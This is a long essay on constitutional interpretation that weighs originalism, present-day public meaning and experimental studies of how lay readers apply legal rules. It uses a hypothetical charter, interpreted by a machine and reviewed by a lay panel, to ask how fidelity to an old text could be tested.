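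A change this large is fairly easy to catch. Solum points out that a modern reader can work out the older meaning of "domestic Violence" from context, because violence within a household fits so poorly next to "Invasion". Readers likewise see that the guarantee of a "Republican Form of Government" does not protect the Republican Party.

But this safeguard works only while the modern reading seems absurd. *The Domestic Violence Clause in New Originalist Theory* argues that the constitutional term could evolve until applying it to spousal abuse no longer seemed absurd. If people came to expect the federal government to step in against abuse in the home, a panel might read the clause in its modern sense without noticing anything odd.

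The Seventh Amendment is harder for a modern reader. It preserves the right to a jury in civil suits at common law where the value in dispute exceeds "twenty dollars". Solum says that "dollar" almost certainly referred to the Spanish silver dollar, and perhaps to other coins with about as much silver. A Spanish dollar weighed 416 grains, so twenty weighed well over a pound. A modern reader would find no sign of this older meaning in the amendment, because "twenty dollars" still makes sense as a sum of money. Solum mentions a law student who wrote an otherwise excellent article about this clause but assumed that it referred to modern banknotes. This is a single anecdote, but panellists reviewing a ruling would usually have studied the clause far less than that student had.

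If "hearing" has changed meaning, a panellist would probably not notice, because the clause still gives a sensible rule when they read the word in its modern sense.

It's hard to say how common such changes are. Lee and Phillips counted how writers used one phrase, which they chose because scholars already knew it had changed. Their count does not measure how well people recover older senses. A researcher could test that by giving people old sentences, without revealing which words had changed, and comparing their paraphrases with how writers of the time used those words. In *Unoriginal Textualism* (2022), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thinks most of the Constitution has barely changed in meaning. For instance, tax bills must still originate in the House of Representatives, and anyone can see what that requires. He treats "domestic violence" and "dollar" as exceptions. He may be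 right, but his exceptions can only include changes that someone has already noticed.

The word "commerce" shows how hard it can be to tell whether a meaning has changed. Congress may regulate commerce "among the several States", and scholars have taken the word to mean trade, manufacturing, all economic activity or even social dealings in general. Schauer says it means the same now, as a matter of language, as it did in 1787. Lee and Phillips found that trade was the dominant sense in founding-era texts. Both claims could be true. But if Lee and Phillips are right, a panellist who took "commerce" to include running a factory would be using a sense that was uncommon at the founding, and she could not tell this from the clause.

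### How researchers recover an older sense

Solum discusses several ways to find out what a word used to mean. One is to rely on one's own sense of the language, as a panellist does. He thinks this works for much of the Constitution, partly because people still read it and its wording helps keep older senses alive. For other words, a researcher needs better evidence.

The best-known dictionaries from the period fit the Constitution poorly. Samuel Johnson published his in London in 1755, 32 years before the convention met, and Noah Webster published his in America in 1828. Each man worked largely alone and relied on a limited sample of texts. Lee and Phillips add that dictionaries usually define single words and do not show which sense was most common. "Domestic" already had a household sense by the early 1600s, and "violence" had meant physical force since the 1300s, so someone who looked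 up both words could wrongly conclude that Article IV was about assaults in the home.

Searchable collections of texts, called corpora, deal with some of these problems. The founding-era collection that Lee and Phillips used holds more than 100,000 texts and 150 million words from 1760 to 1799. It combines printed books and pamphlets, letters to and from six leading founders, and legal materials. A researcher can search for a whole phrase, sort its uses by sense, and check whether lawyers used it differently from other people. Anyone can repeat the search, which makes it harder to pick only convenient quotations.

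A corpus contains only what people wrote down and others kept. Lee and Phillips acknowledge that theirs comes overwhelmingly from white men, most of them educated and prominent. When they used it, it also lacked newspapers and the state ratification debates. It can show that "domestic violence" usually meant insurrection in surviving documents, but it provides little evidence of how a servant or a Massachusetts farmer used a disputed word.

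Researchers can also immerse themselves in the period's diaries, fiction, newspapers and pamphlets until they pick up its habits of speech. Solum says it is a difficult empirical question whether this immersion makes anyone truly competent in the older language. Developers attempt something similar when they train language models on old texts. Solum recommends using all these methods together. Agreement among them is strong evidence for a meaning, and the researcher has to explain any disagreement.

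Historians and corpus researchers disagree about which documents to trust. Rakove starts with the records of the drafting and ratifying debates, then adds the political theory of the time and the practical disputes that the founders had recently lived through. Lee and Phillips worry that people in a debate are trying to win it, so they prefer documents by people who were not thinking about the Constitution. Their preference seems sensible for "dollar", which people used every day. It is less convincing for "executive power", because if Rakove is right, the debates helped give that term its meaning.

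A lay panel that sees only the clause and the ruling has none of this historical evidence. Officials could supply it, and panellists could probably understand a table showing how often people used "hearing" for a proceeding with no human in charge. But the panel's verdict would then depend mostly on the table. The panel would add something only if the evidence left room for judgment, or if panellists could spot a mistake in how the researchers had classified the examples.

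The founders of a new charter could make this easier by preserving a large sample of ordinary speech and writing from the year of adoption, including from people whose words are usually missing from archives. They could also ask a panel of their contemporaries how they understood each clause and keep the answers. Reviewers eighty years later could then compare a ruling with what the first readers said, at least on the questions the panel was asked.

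### Reading the text as the public reads it now

Schauer would not consider the panel's ignorance of history a defect. He argues that officials can follow a constitution's text strictly without being originalists, by giving its words their current public meaning. Like most originalists, he thinks words have a public meaning apart from anyone's intentions. If shells washed up on a beach in the shape of the letters C-A-T, people would think of a cat, even though nobody had meant anything by it. An originalist who believes the Constitution's words had such a meaning in 1791 has to accept that they also have one today.

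Schauer prefers the present meaning because a constitution has to guide people who aren't judges. The Supreme Court decided only 59 cases with full opinions after oral argument in its 2019 term, but police officers, prosecutors, city councillors and teachers have to follow the Constitution every day, often with no ruling to go by and no time for historical research. Drivers stop at a stop sign without waiting for a court to interpret it. Schauer thinks a constitution restrains officials best when they can follow it just as directly, which requires its words to mean what the officials take them to mean. Tom Bell reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that people must be able to understand what they consent to, but Schauer's argument does not depend on consent.

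Under Schauer's approach, as under Bell's, a panel of present-day readers would be well placed to judge what a clause means, but it would not be testing fidelity. Schauer accepts that his approach would give a different result for the twenty-dollar threshold.

A lay panel may still not be quite the audience he has in mind, because he asks how the people whom a constitution addresses would understand it, and he is mainly concerned with officials. For the charter's hearing clause, that means whoever decides on detention. If the state has given that job to an AI system, the argument that busy officials need plain words is weaker, because such a system might be able to search the archives in seconds. The argument would still apply to human guards, and to a detainee who wanted to know his rights without relying on a machine's explanation.

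In a footnote, Schauer credits Tara Grove and John Harrison with the suggestion that if present and original meanings usually coincide, the present meaning is useful evidence of the original one, even for an originalist. This is probably the best argument for using a modern panel to test fidelity. However, it concerns the Constitution as a whole, and a panel would not see a random sample of clauses. Disputes tend to arise where a clause can be read in two ways, and a word whose meaning has shifted creates a second reading. The panel could therefore be less reliable on the clauses it judges than the overall similarity of the two meanings would suggest.

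The originalist reply to Schauer rests on fixation, the idea that a text's meaning is set when it is written. If officials followed present meaning instead, a change in everyday speech could alter a constitutional right without anyone having voted for it. Originalists such as Jack Balkin and Solum use "domestic violence" to make this seem plainly wrong. The example is weak against Schauer because he also rejects reading the phrase as violence in the home, and a present-day reader can rule that reading out from the surrounding words. "Dollar" is a better example because, under Schauer's approach, a right that the founders tied to a quantity of silver now depends on a paper currency that did not exist then.

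### Whether there is a fixed meaning to recover

The originalist reply works only if the past contains a meaning that later readers can find. Frederick Mark Gedicks, in *The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods* (2020), denies that it does. He draws on philosophical hermeneutics, a theory of understanding associated with Hans-Georg Gadamer, which holds that past and present together make up the meaning of an old text. Readers always bring their own concerns to the text, and its meaning arises from their effort to understand it. On his view, an original public meaning untouched by the present never existed, so better evidence or more careful methods could not recover it.

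Gedicks's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision in which the Supreme Court held that racially segregated public schools violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The Court did not rest its decision on the amendment's original meaning, and most scholars still think that people in 1868 did not generally understand it to forbid segregated schools. *Brown* has since become so central to American law that lawyers distrust any theory that implies it was wrongly decided. Originalists responded by arguing that the original meaning had supported the decision all along. Gedicks argues that *Brown* helped lead them to believe in racial equality and that they read the amendment with that belief, rather than simply accusing them of bending history to suit their theory.

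The example of originalists defending *Brown* is convincing evidence that present commitments shape how people read the past, but weaker evidence that there was nothing in the past to get right. Those originalists may have let their commitments lead them to a false conclusion, or to a true one for bad reasons, and both descriptions assume a fact about 1868. Some facts about past usage also look secure. Present concerns can't change how often surviving texts from before 1980 used "domestic violence" to mean a riot. Gedicks could answer that a count of uses doesn't by itself establish a meaning, and that researchers' present questions shape what they count. That answer is more persuasive for "equal protection" than for "dollar".

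If Gedicks is right, no one, including a lay panel, could test a ruling's fidelity to a fixed meaning. The machine interpreter's account of what the charter's first readers understood would, like the panel's, depend partly on the present, including the questions people now ask it and whatever its developers had trained it to emphasize. A researcher could still count how people used "hearing" in the year of adoption. But the first readers may never have asked whether a machine could conduct a hearing, and on a question like that it is much harder to separate what they understood from what a later reader adds.

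## Experiments on how lay people read legal rules

Over the past decade, several American law professors have used methods from psychology and linguistics to study how people without legal training read rules, and whether judges describe that reading correctly. Most of this work concerns what words mean to people now. One line of research, on a 1964 civil rights law, tries to recover an older meaning from present-day readers. A lay panel would have to do the same, because researchers cannot question the charter's first readers.

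### Judging a single word

Lawyers often argue about an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people disagree about bicycles. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) used the word "vehicle" to test dictionaries and large searchable collections of texts, which judges often consult instead of asking people.

Tobia recruited 206 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group said whether each of ten things, such as a bus, a bicycle and an aeroplane, was a vehicle. The second group judged whether each thing was an "ailac", an invented word. Tobia gave them a dictionary definition of "vehicle", "a means of carrying or transporting something", but told them it defined "ailac" so that they could not rely on what they already knew. The third group also judged ailacs, but from the words that most often appear near "vehicle"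 in a collection of news stories and sample sentences with "ailac" in place of "vehicle".

The dictionary group mostly agreed with the people who had used their own sense of the word. The group with the news data did much worse. Most of them denied that bicycles, aeroplanes and golf carts were ailacs, and only about half accepted a bus. This is probably because journalists who write "vehicle" usually mean a car, so counting uses shows what is typical but misses much of what the word covers. Tobia found support for this when he asked 82 other people how typical each thing was as a vehicle and whether it was technically one. Answers from the news data closely followed the ratings for typicality, while the dictionary answers followed the ratings for what technically counts.

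Dictionaries also failed on harder examples because they included too much. Tobia gave a longer list to 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 lay people, and most of the judges who worked from the definition counted a baby carrier as a vehicle. He then tested ten words, including "weapon" and "furniture", on another 2,835 people. Someone who relied on only one of these tools would typically have been wrong in 20–35% of cases. Tobia calculated these rates by taking people's unaided judgments as correct, and the rates vary with how many people have to agree before something counts as a vehicle. They also do not measure how often real judges go wrong, because judges read the rest of the law as well.

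When they relied on their own sense of "vehicle", the judges, students and lay people gave very similar answers. For an everyday word, a panel would therefore lose little by having no lawyers on it. About half of each group thought a canoe was a vehicle, so legal training did not settle the hard cases. About 5% of each group said that a car was not a vehicle, perhaps through carelessness. If twelve such people answered separately, then almost half the time they would not unanimously agree that a car is a vehicle.

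Tobia's results also weaken the historical evidence that a researcher might use to challenge a panel's verdict. He imagines a constitutional amendment of 2020 that requires people to register "vehicles", and a dispute in 2220 about what the word meant. An interpreter using a dictionary from 2020 might conclude that people had to register their roller skates, and one using a text collection might exempt aeroplanes. Tobia argues that if a method misses what a word means to people today, we should expect it to miss past meanings too, unless there is some reason to think it works better on older texts. He also warns against concluding that a word excludes something because no text in a collection uses it that way. When the charter was new, people may never have written about a hearing before a machine because no machine could conduct one, so the lack of examples would not show that the word "hearing"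 excluded it.

Tobia used people's judgments as the standard in his experiments because he was asking what "vehicle" means to them now. Panellists in 2220 interpreting a word from 2020 would know only how their own century uses it. His results do not indicate whether their judgments would be a better guide to its 2020 meaning than a dictionary from that time.

### Reading a whole rule

A word's scope can change when it appears in a rule. Most people in Tobia's experiments called an aeroplane a vehicle, but in 1931 the Supreme Court held that a federal law about stolen vehicles did not apply to a stolen aeroplane. In that law, the word "vehicle" came at the end of a list of cars, trucks and motorcycles. Under the legal principle of *ejusdem generis*, a general word at the end of such a list covers only things of the same kind as the other items. This is one of dozens of rules of interpretation,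 or canons, that judges apply to statutes. A common defence of the canons is that ordinary readers follow them anyway.

Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, tested fourteen canons. They recruited 4,500 people, using quotas to make the sample resemble the American population, and analysed the answers of the 4,430 who passed their checks. Participants read short rules and chose among possible meanings. Some saw the rules presented as laws, some as company policies, and some with nonsense words in place of the important terms. Because earlier questions might affect later answers, the main analysis used only each person's first answer, so each percentage for the laws and company policies is based on only about seventy people.

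The table gives the share who chose the reading that the canon predicts, for five of the examples.

| Wording of the rule | Reading the canon predicts | As a law | As a company rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "records, documents, or tangible objects" | Only objects similar to records or documents, so not a fish | 62% | 63% |
| Erasing writing from the same three things | Only objects similar to records or documents | 78% | 83% |
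| "a bank; a financial institution; or a savings and loan association" | The kind of bank that holds money | 88% | 77% |
| "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages" | Only other alcoholic drinks | 70% | 62% |
| No one may enter restaurants "with dogs or cats" | No ban on other animals, such as a rabbit | 52% | 36% |

The 62% and 63% in the company versions were too close to an even split to count as support for the canon. The result in the last row contradicts the lawyers' canon that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. Most people thought that a company's ban on dogs and cats also covered some other things, such as a pet rabbit.

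Of the 64 people whose first question was about a company rule containing "his", 54 took the word to include everyone. Readers also took a ban on setting off "a rocket" to cover several rockets, and most took "any law enforcement officer" to mean officers in the country that had passed the law. Tobia and colleagues call this way of reading non-literal. A fish is literally a tangible object, and "any" officer literally includes one in another country. People widened or narrowed the words to fit the setting, although most had never learned the canons.

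This gives a panel some value as a check on a machine that reads too literally. Read literally, the charter's clause "no person shall be confined without a hearing" could forbid a parent to send a child to her room without a hearing. If a machine interpreter ruled that it did, panellists would probably see that the clause was never about that. But people use the context they know to make such adjustments, and the panellists live eighty years after the charter's first readers. The more they adjust the words, the more their present-day assumptions can affect the reading.

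Tobia and colleagues put the same questions about laws to 122 law students at the start of a course on legislation, and most of the results were similar. They acknowledge that they tested only a few examples of each canon and that their online sample left out people who do not speak English. They also deliberately avoided what they call mock judging, in which people read a full statute and decide a case. They argue that ordinary readers may interpret a phrase competently and still be unable to weigh everything else that bears on a real dispute. Reviewing whole rulings would be close to mock judging, so these results support a narrower job for a lay panel, such as telling officials how it understands a disputed phrase in its sentence.

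Even reporting what a rule conveys may involve values. Lawyers distinguish canons about language from "substantive" canons, which express a policy, such as the presumption that a new law does not punish past conduct. In *The Interpretation of Law*, Tobia and Slocum (2022) studied whether 1,520 lay readers implicitly follow some substantive canons, and argue that some of these are also about language. If so, a panellist who assumes that a law is not retroactive may be reporting what it conveys to her, even though the assumption also reflects a view about fairness.

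### Words that sound legal

Justice Amy Coney Barrett describes textualist judges as "agents of the people" and infers that they should give a law's words their ordinary meaning, because the people would understand them that way. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, 2023) ran five studies with 4,365 participants to test whether people do read laws this way. They found that people regularly take words in a law to have a technical legal meaning. Participants considered both whether a word appeared in a law and whether it was the sort of word that has a legal sense. They credited legal experts with knowing what such terms mean and deferred to the experts' interpretations, though they could still be competent users of the words themselves.

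Like "recess", the words "tribunal", "intent" and "reasonable" have both an everyday and a legal sense. Judges also disagree about such words. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), Barrett wrote for a majority that treated "access" to a computer as a technical term. Justice Clarence Thomas and two colleagues dissented, relying on the ordinary meaning, which they thought led to the opposite result.

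Ordinary readers therefore do not always give the words of a law their ordinary meaning. A judge who wants to be faithful to these readers will sometimes have to use a word's legal meaning, because that is what they take the law to convey. Someone who cannot define "tribunal" may take it to mean roughly "whatever lawyers mean by that". This is close to Solum's view that the public can rely on experts for technical terms, and the 2023 studies suggest that readers today do so. The results also narrow his disagreement with McGinnis and Rappaport, since a public that defers to lawyers will often end up with the lawyers' meaning.

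The finding mostly weakens the case for a lay panel, because if panellists defer to experts about a word, their agreement with the experts' reading adds almost no evidence about what the word means. They could still report whether the word struck them as legal, which Solum would find useful. "Hearing" seems to belong with "tribunal", since people use it every day and courts use it for a formal proceeding. A panellist who noticed the legal sense would want expert advice, so officials would need to find advisers who had not learned the word from the machine's rulings.

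The habit of deferring could change over time, so a survey of Americans in the 2020s cannot show how many people in 1788 preferred the common use of "ex post facto" to the lawyers' use, as George Mason did.

### An even split over "modify"

Sometimes lay readers give no clear answer for a judge to follow. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a law that required telephone companies to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission and let the commission "modify any requirement". The commission had excused every long-distance company except AT&T from filing. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that "modify" means to change modestly and that this change was too large. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the commission had acted within its power.

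Shlomo Klapper, Soren Schmidt and Tor Tarantola, whose survey Grove discusses, described the law to 534 American adults and asked how much they agreed that the commission's action was lawful. Of those surveyed, 52% sided with Stevens. The margin of error is about four points, so the survey does not show which side most Americans would take.

Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, propose settling contract disputes by surveying the public and adopting the meaning a majority supports. Under that rule Stevens would have won. A majority rule makes some sense for contracts, because the parties need an answer and the people surveyed usually speak the same English as the people who signed. It makes less sense as a test of fidelity, because by Solum's standard a public that splits 52 to 48 has no shared meaning, and the verdict of a small panel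 drawn from it would depend mostly on who happened to be chosen.

Grove also doubts that the general public is the right group to ask, because the law's main readers were the commission and the telephone companies, who knew the history of the regulations. Klapper and his colleagues concede that experts in rate regulation would view "modify" differently, though they still think the commission could have used a survey to learn what the word meant. Another weakness, which a panel would share, is that they asked whether the action was lawful, so each answer combined the meaning of "modify" with a judgment about how big the change was. A respondent who agreed with Scalia that the word means a modest change might still have sided with Stevens, because letting small companies skip some paperwork sounded modest to her.

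### Title VII and the public of 1964

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) combined three cases. Clayton County fired Gerald Bostock after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company, Altitude Express, fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned being gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when it hired her, after she said she planned to live and work as a woman. All three employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against someone "because of" that person's sex.

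The justices agreed that the law's public meaning in 1964 should decide the case, but disagreed about what that meaning was. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 referred only to the biological difference between men and women. Even so, he reasoned, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would not fire a woman for the same thing, has treated him worse because of his sex. Justice Samuel Alito replied that a survey of every living American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who read the law that way.

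Before the Court ruled, the law professor James Macleod ran something like Alito's poll, though on present-day people. *Finding Original Public Meaning* (Macleod 2021) reports these experiments, which used a nationally representative sample. Participants read short accounts of a firing and said, among other things, whether the employer had fired the employee "because of" the employee's "sex". Macleod calls this an applied-meaning experiment because it shows how readers apply the words to a case rather than how they define them.

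He ran four studies. One concerned sexual orientation, as in the Bostock and Zarda cases, and another a transgender employee, as in the Stephens case. A third concerned discrimination against an employee who did not fit a gender stereotype. Courts had long accepted that as sex discrimination, so it gave him a settled case for comparison. The fourth returned to sexual orientation but reversed the story's moral valence.

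In *Because of Sex*, an earlier summary of this research, Macleod reported that most readers thought an employer who fired someone for being gay or transgender had also fired that person because of sex. The majorities were larger when he used another phrase from Title VII, which forbids making sex a "motivating factor". Readers thought the law covered sexual-orientation discrimination at least as clearly as the stereotype case, and transgender discrimination more clearly. He concluded that the *Bostock* majority was "probably right" about how an ordinary reader of 1964 would have understood the law.

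The study with the reversed moral valence tests whether readers who disapprove of a firing call it sex discrimination because they want to blame the employer. If that explained the results, reversing who seemed to be in the wrong should have changed them. Macleod kept to his conclusion after this test. The worry is reasonable, since *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022) found that people struggle to separate what a statute means from the policy they prefer.

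Macleod gave his readers a narrow definition of "sex" from the time of the law's adoption, so that a broader modern sense of the word could not explain their answers. For the rest of the phrase, he relied on the justices' agreement that its ordinary meaning had not changed since 1964. In *The Meaning of Sex*, Eskridge, Slocum and Gries (2021) argue that none of the justices' opinions defined "sex" properly, and that laws that stay in force for decades are inherently dynamic.

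Officials could likewise tell a lay panel what "hearing" meant in the year of adoption and ask them to apply that definition. Supplying a definition worked for Title VII because everyone knew which word's meaning might have changed, and the employees had accepted the narrow sense for the sake of argument. In the charter's case, the word whose meaning may have changed is the one in dispute. If officials defined a hearing as an occasion when a person answers the case against him before another person, they would decide the case themselves. Panellists would fill the gap from their own experience if the definition left out who presides.

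#### Whether the present can stand in for 1964

Grove objects that nobody can test Alito's claim by surveying people in the twenty-first century, because the claim was about what the public of 1964 would have thought. She gives examples of how differently officials applied the same words at the time. In 1967 a federal court in Louisiana upheld an airline's policy of firing female flight attendants who married, reasoning that the airline was discriminating against married people. In 1969 an appeals court allowed an employer to treat mothers of young children differently from fathers when hiring, though the Supreme Court later set that decision aside. Grove writes that almost no one in 1964 would have seen sexual harassment as sex discrimination. Many lawyers would now use all three as textbook examples of sex discrimination.

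These were mostly the views of judges and officials, so they are imperfect evidence about the public, but they show a gap in Macleod's method. Changes in the dictionary meaning of "sex" would not explain the flight attendants' case. People applied the law differently because they assumed that a married woman could not do the job, and giving a modern reader a 1964 definition does not make her share that assumption.

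How much this matters depends on what the experiment is meant to recover. If Solum is right that such expectations are not part of what a text conveys, modern readers who lack the old beliefs about women might apply the words of 1964 more accurately than people did at the time. Alito treated the expectations as evidence of what the words conveyed, and on that view modern readers are the wrong people to ask. Macleod's experiments cannot settle that disagreement, but they are good evidence that present-day English speakers, working with the older definition, apply the phrase as the majority did. Extending that result to the public of 1964 requires assuming that people then would have applied the words as people do now, and Grove's examples count against that assumption.

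Grove also argues that the majority was describing a reasonable reader and considered it irrelevant that few people in 1964 expected the result, so a survey cannot show that the majority was right either. Macleod (2025), in *Surveys and Experiments in Statutory Interpretation*, replies to critics that experiments are highly informative whether meaning depends on actual people or on a more stylised reader. He thinks that textualists could make their theory testable by specifying in advance what they are looking for, but that the results might disappoint them.

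#### How much depends on the question

Tobia and Mikhail (2021), in *Two Types of Empirical Textualism*, ran their own experiment on discrimination "because of" sex and reached a more qualified conclusion, finding some support for the majority but results that varied with the question asked. They explain the justices' disagreement by distinguishing two ideas of ordinary meaning. Alito and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who also dissented, asked how ordinary people would understand the law. Gorsuch started from the common understanding of its terms, added the meanings courts had given them, and worked out what followed. A person can accept each of Gorsuch's steps and still not call Bostock's firing sex discrimination in conversation.

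Macleod also says that textualists have to decide what question would reveal a reader's understanding and what outside information the reader may use to answer it, and that they have made both choices inconsistently. The charter's officials would face the same choices. They could ask panellists whether the detained man had a hearing, whether a session before a machine is a hearing, or whether the ruling follows from a definition that everyone accepts. If the answers differed, whoever wrote the question would have influenced the verdict, so it would be safer to settle the wording before anyone knew how the machine had ruled.

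A panel may also agree with a ruling without agreeing with its reasoning. Gorsuch took "because of" to mean that the firing would not have happened but for the employee's sex. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, Macleod had earlier given nearly 1,500 jury-eligible people short stories modelled on cases in which the Court had used that test. He concluded in *Ordinary Causation* that their answers raised serious concerns about how courts had decided such cases. So lay readers could reach Gorsuch's result in *Bostock* while using "because of" differently from him. If officials treated a panel's approval of a ruling as support for the machine's definition of a word, they might apply that definition in later cases where the same panel would reject it.

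### From statutes to a constitution

Nearly all of these experiments used statutes, or short rules that resemble them. *What Is Original Public Meaning* explains that the term covers the meaning of a constitution or a statute at its enactment, so originalists look for the same thing in both. Some reading habits probably also carry over from statutes to constitutions. The US Constitution allows Congress to remove a president for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". Someone who takes "other beverages" after a list of spirits to mean alcoholic ones would presumably expect the other crimes to be comparable to treason and bribery. The Ninth Amendment bars interpreters from treating the Constitution's list of rights as complete. People split almost evenly over whether a law about dogs and cats covered only those animals, which suggests that the drafters had good reason to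 state this explicitly.

Experiments on modern readers may reveal little about how the Constitution's first readers understood it. For example, the Constitution refers to the president as "he". Tobia, Slocum and Nourse note that hardly anyone now thinks such pronouns exclude women, and their survey fits that consensus, but it cannot show whether readers in 1787 understood "he" the same way.

Grove's point about specialist audiences is weaker for a constitution than for a law on telephone rates, at least if Solum is right that the drafters wrote for the public. But constitutional language is often more abstract. If the public is evenly split on whether a canoe is a vehicle, phrases such as "equal protection" will probably divide people more, because they have fewer examples that everybody accepts. Fallon would expect the first readers to have been just as divided.

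Constitutions are also often much older than Title VII, which was 56 years old when the Court decided *Bostock*. A researcher could then have asked 74-year-olds how they used the statute's words when they were eighteen, in 1964, though decades of court decisions and public argument would have affected what they remembered. The charter is eighty years old, so its officials cannot do the same.

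## Experiments and surveys on whether lay verdicts follow approval of the result

None of the charter's first readers are left to ask, so its officials have to rely on how present-day panellists judge a ruling. Sceptics of lay review expect panellists to call a ruling faithful when they like the result. Some judges insist that they can separate a ruling's faithfulness from their own preferences. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down Texas's ban on same-sex sodomy. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, called the ban "uncommonly silly" and wrote that as a legislator he would vote to repeal it, but he thought the Constitution permitted it. Pryor (2016), in *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, asks whether treating a question as a legal one can help people in general to set their preferences aside, and takes no view on whether Thomas was sincere.

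A panel would be useless as a test of fidelity if readers' verdicts depended only on whether they approved of the result, whatever the clause said. If approval only shifted verdicts that the wording also influenced, a panel could still provide some evidence. How much would depend on the size of the shift and the kinds of case in which it is largest.

### The wording of a rule and the conduct it is meant to prevent

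Psychologists have studied this with simple rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, asked 272 volunteers about a restaurant that bans dogs to keep them from bothering customers. Of the volunteers, 96% thought that a customer with a misbehaving dog broke the rule, and 7% thought that a customer with a goldfish did. A guide dog is a dog but bothers nobody, and 48% said that its owner broke the rule.

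In a second study, 200 volunteers considered four rules, including a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wants clean floors. When someone violated a rule's wording but not its purpose, for example by trying on brand new shoes, the volunteers called it a violation about 62% of the time. When someone went against the purpose but not the wording, for example by walking in with muddy bare feet, they did so about 22% of the time. The wording affected their verdicts more than the purpose did, but the purpose clearly mattered too.

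Someone who considers a rule's purpose may be respecting the rule-maker's intentions rather than following her own approval. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, separated the two by inventing rules with evil purposes. In one story, a family forbids its members to touch anyone outside the home. Some participants read that the family wanted to avoid a dangerous virus, and others that it wanted to keep its race pure. The participants, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland, rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a person had violated the rule. The table gives their average ratings across four such stories.

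| What the person did | Rule with a good purpose | Rule with an evil purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Respected the wording and the purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Respected the wording but defeated the purpose | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Broke the wording but respected the purpose | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Broke the wording and defeated the purpose | 6.25 | 4.78 |

People rated someone who broke both the wording and the purpose of an evil rule an average of 4.78, on the "violated" side of the scale. If they had judged by approval instead of by reading the rule, they would have excused anyone who defied an evil one. In most comparisons, whether someone broke the wording changed the ratings by two and a half to three points.

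The purpose shifted the students' answers by about two points when it was good. When it was evil, the shift was about a third of a point, which could be chance. So these students respected the rule-maker's intentions only if they approved of them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a panel will read a charter as its founders meant it. If records showed that the founders wanted hearings mainly to make troublemakers confess in public, that purpose might help explain what they meant by "hearing", but a modern panel would probably give it no weight.

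Approval of the person involved can affect the verdict even when it has nothing to do with the rule. Flanagan and colleagues gave 168 other students stories such as one about a blind customer who takes a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. In one version the customer looked after the dog well, and in another he was cruel to it. When a person had broken only the wording of the rule, the average rating was 2.60 if he was otherwise blameless and 4.37 if he was not. This difference was smaller than the effect of the wording in the first study, but it moved the average across the midpoint of the scale, from "did not violate" to "violated".

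The students may have called the cruel owner a rule-breaker because they had no other way to condemn him. Flanagan and colleagues tested this by asking 213 online participants to rate the person's morality and his compliance with the rule separately. They also told participants that the country's constitution did not mention individual rights, so that nobody could assume an unjust law was invalid. The effect shrank but did not disappear. When the person had broken only the wording of the rule, the average rating rose from 4.06 to 4.74 if he was also to blame for something else. Across all the cases, the wording accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings and blameworthiness for about 0.2%.

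These results partly support the sceptic, but they don't establish that a verdict shows only approval. They also suggest where a panel would be most likely to go wrong. In another experiment, with 404 people and no time limit, Flanagan and colleagues varied how easy it was to guess a rule's purpose from its wording. When the purpose was obscure, people thought that breaking the wording was a clearer violation than defeating the purpose. When it was obvious, they thought by a narrow margin that defeating the purpose was the clearer violation.

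The hearing clause has a fairly obvious purpose, which is to give a person the chance to answer before he loses his liberty. Suppose "hearing" originally required a human being, and the machine gave the detained man a full and fair chance to answer. The government would then have broken the wording but respected the purpose. People are most forgiving of that kind of breach when the purpose is easy to see and the rule-breaker seems blameless. If the man also looked dangerous, panellists might think the government had behaved well. They could then approve an unfaithful ruling even though each had considered what the clause says.

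### When the text leaves room

In most of these stories it was clear whether someone had violated a rule's wording, but disputes that reach a constitutional interpreter are often less clear. Struchiner and colleagues wrote 24 borderline cases for a third study. In one, a law forbids drivers to send text messages, and a driver causes a serious accident while dictating a message to his phone. Some of the 175 volunteers judged whether the people in these cases had broken the rule, others whether the rule's wording covered their conduct, and others whether they were morally to blame.

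Across the 24 cases, verdicts about the rule correlated at 0.55 with judgments about the wording and at 0.61 with judgments about blame, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few cases, both figures are too imprecise to show that blame matters more. But blame seemed to matter about as much as the wording, which it had not in the studies of clear cases. Most of the volunteers had some legal training, so lay ignorance cannot explain the result.

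The difference may have come from the questions asked rather than the borderline cases. In the earlier studies, participants answered questions about the wording and the purpose alongside the question about the rule, whereas each person in the third study answered only one kind of question. Struchiner and colleagues therefore went back to clear cases with 364 more volunteers and varied which questions they asked. People who were not asked whether the person in the case was to blame rated harmless breaches of the wording about the same as harmful conduct that respected it, with averages of 3.46 and 3.54 on the seven-point scale. Among people who were also asked about blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45.

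So how much the text dominates in simple cases depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Officials who ask a panel a single question, such as "Is this ruling faithful?", would be using the form that left the most room for moral judgment in this experiment.

In *Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?* (2008), Furgeson, Babcock and Shane similarly found that a hypothetical law's effect on policy influenced whether law students judged it constitutional. They varied that effect but kept the legal evidence the same. Liberal students were more likely to overturn a law that cut taxes than one that raised them, and conservative students did the opposite. Because the legal evidence never varied, the experiment cannot show how much weight the students gave it, or whether policy replaced law in their reasoning.

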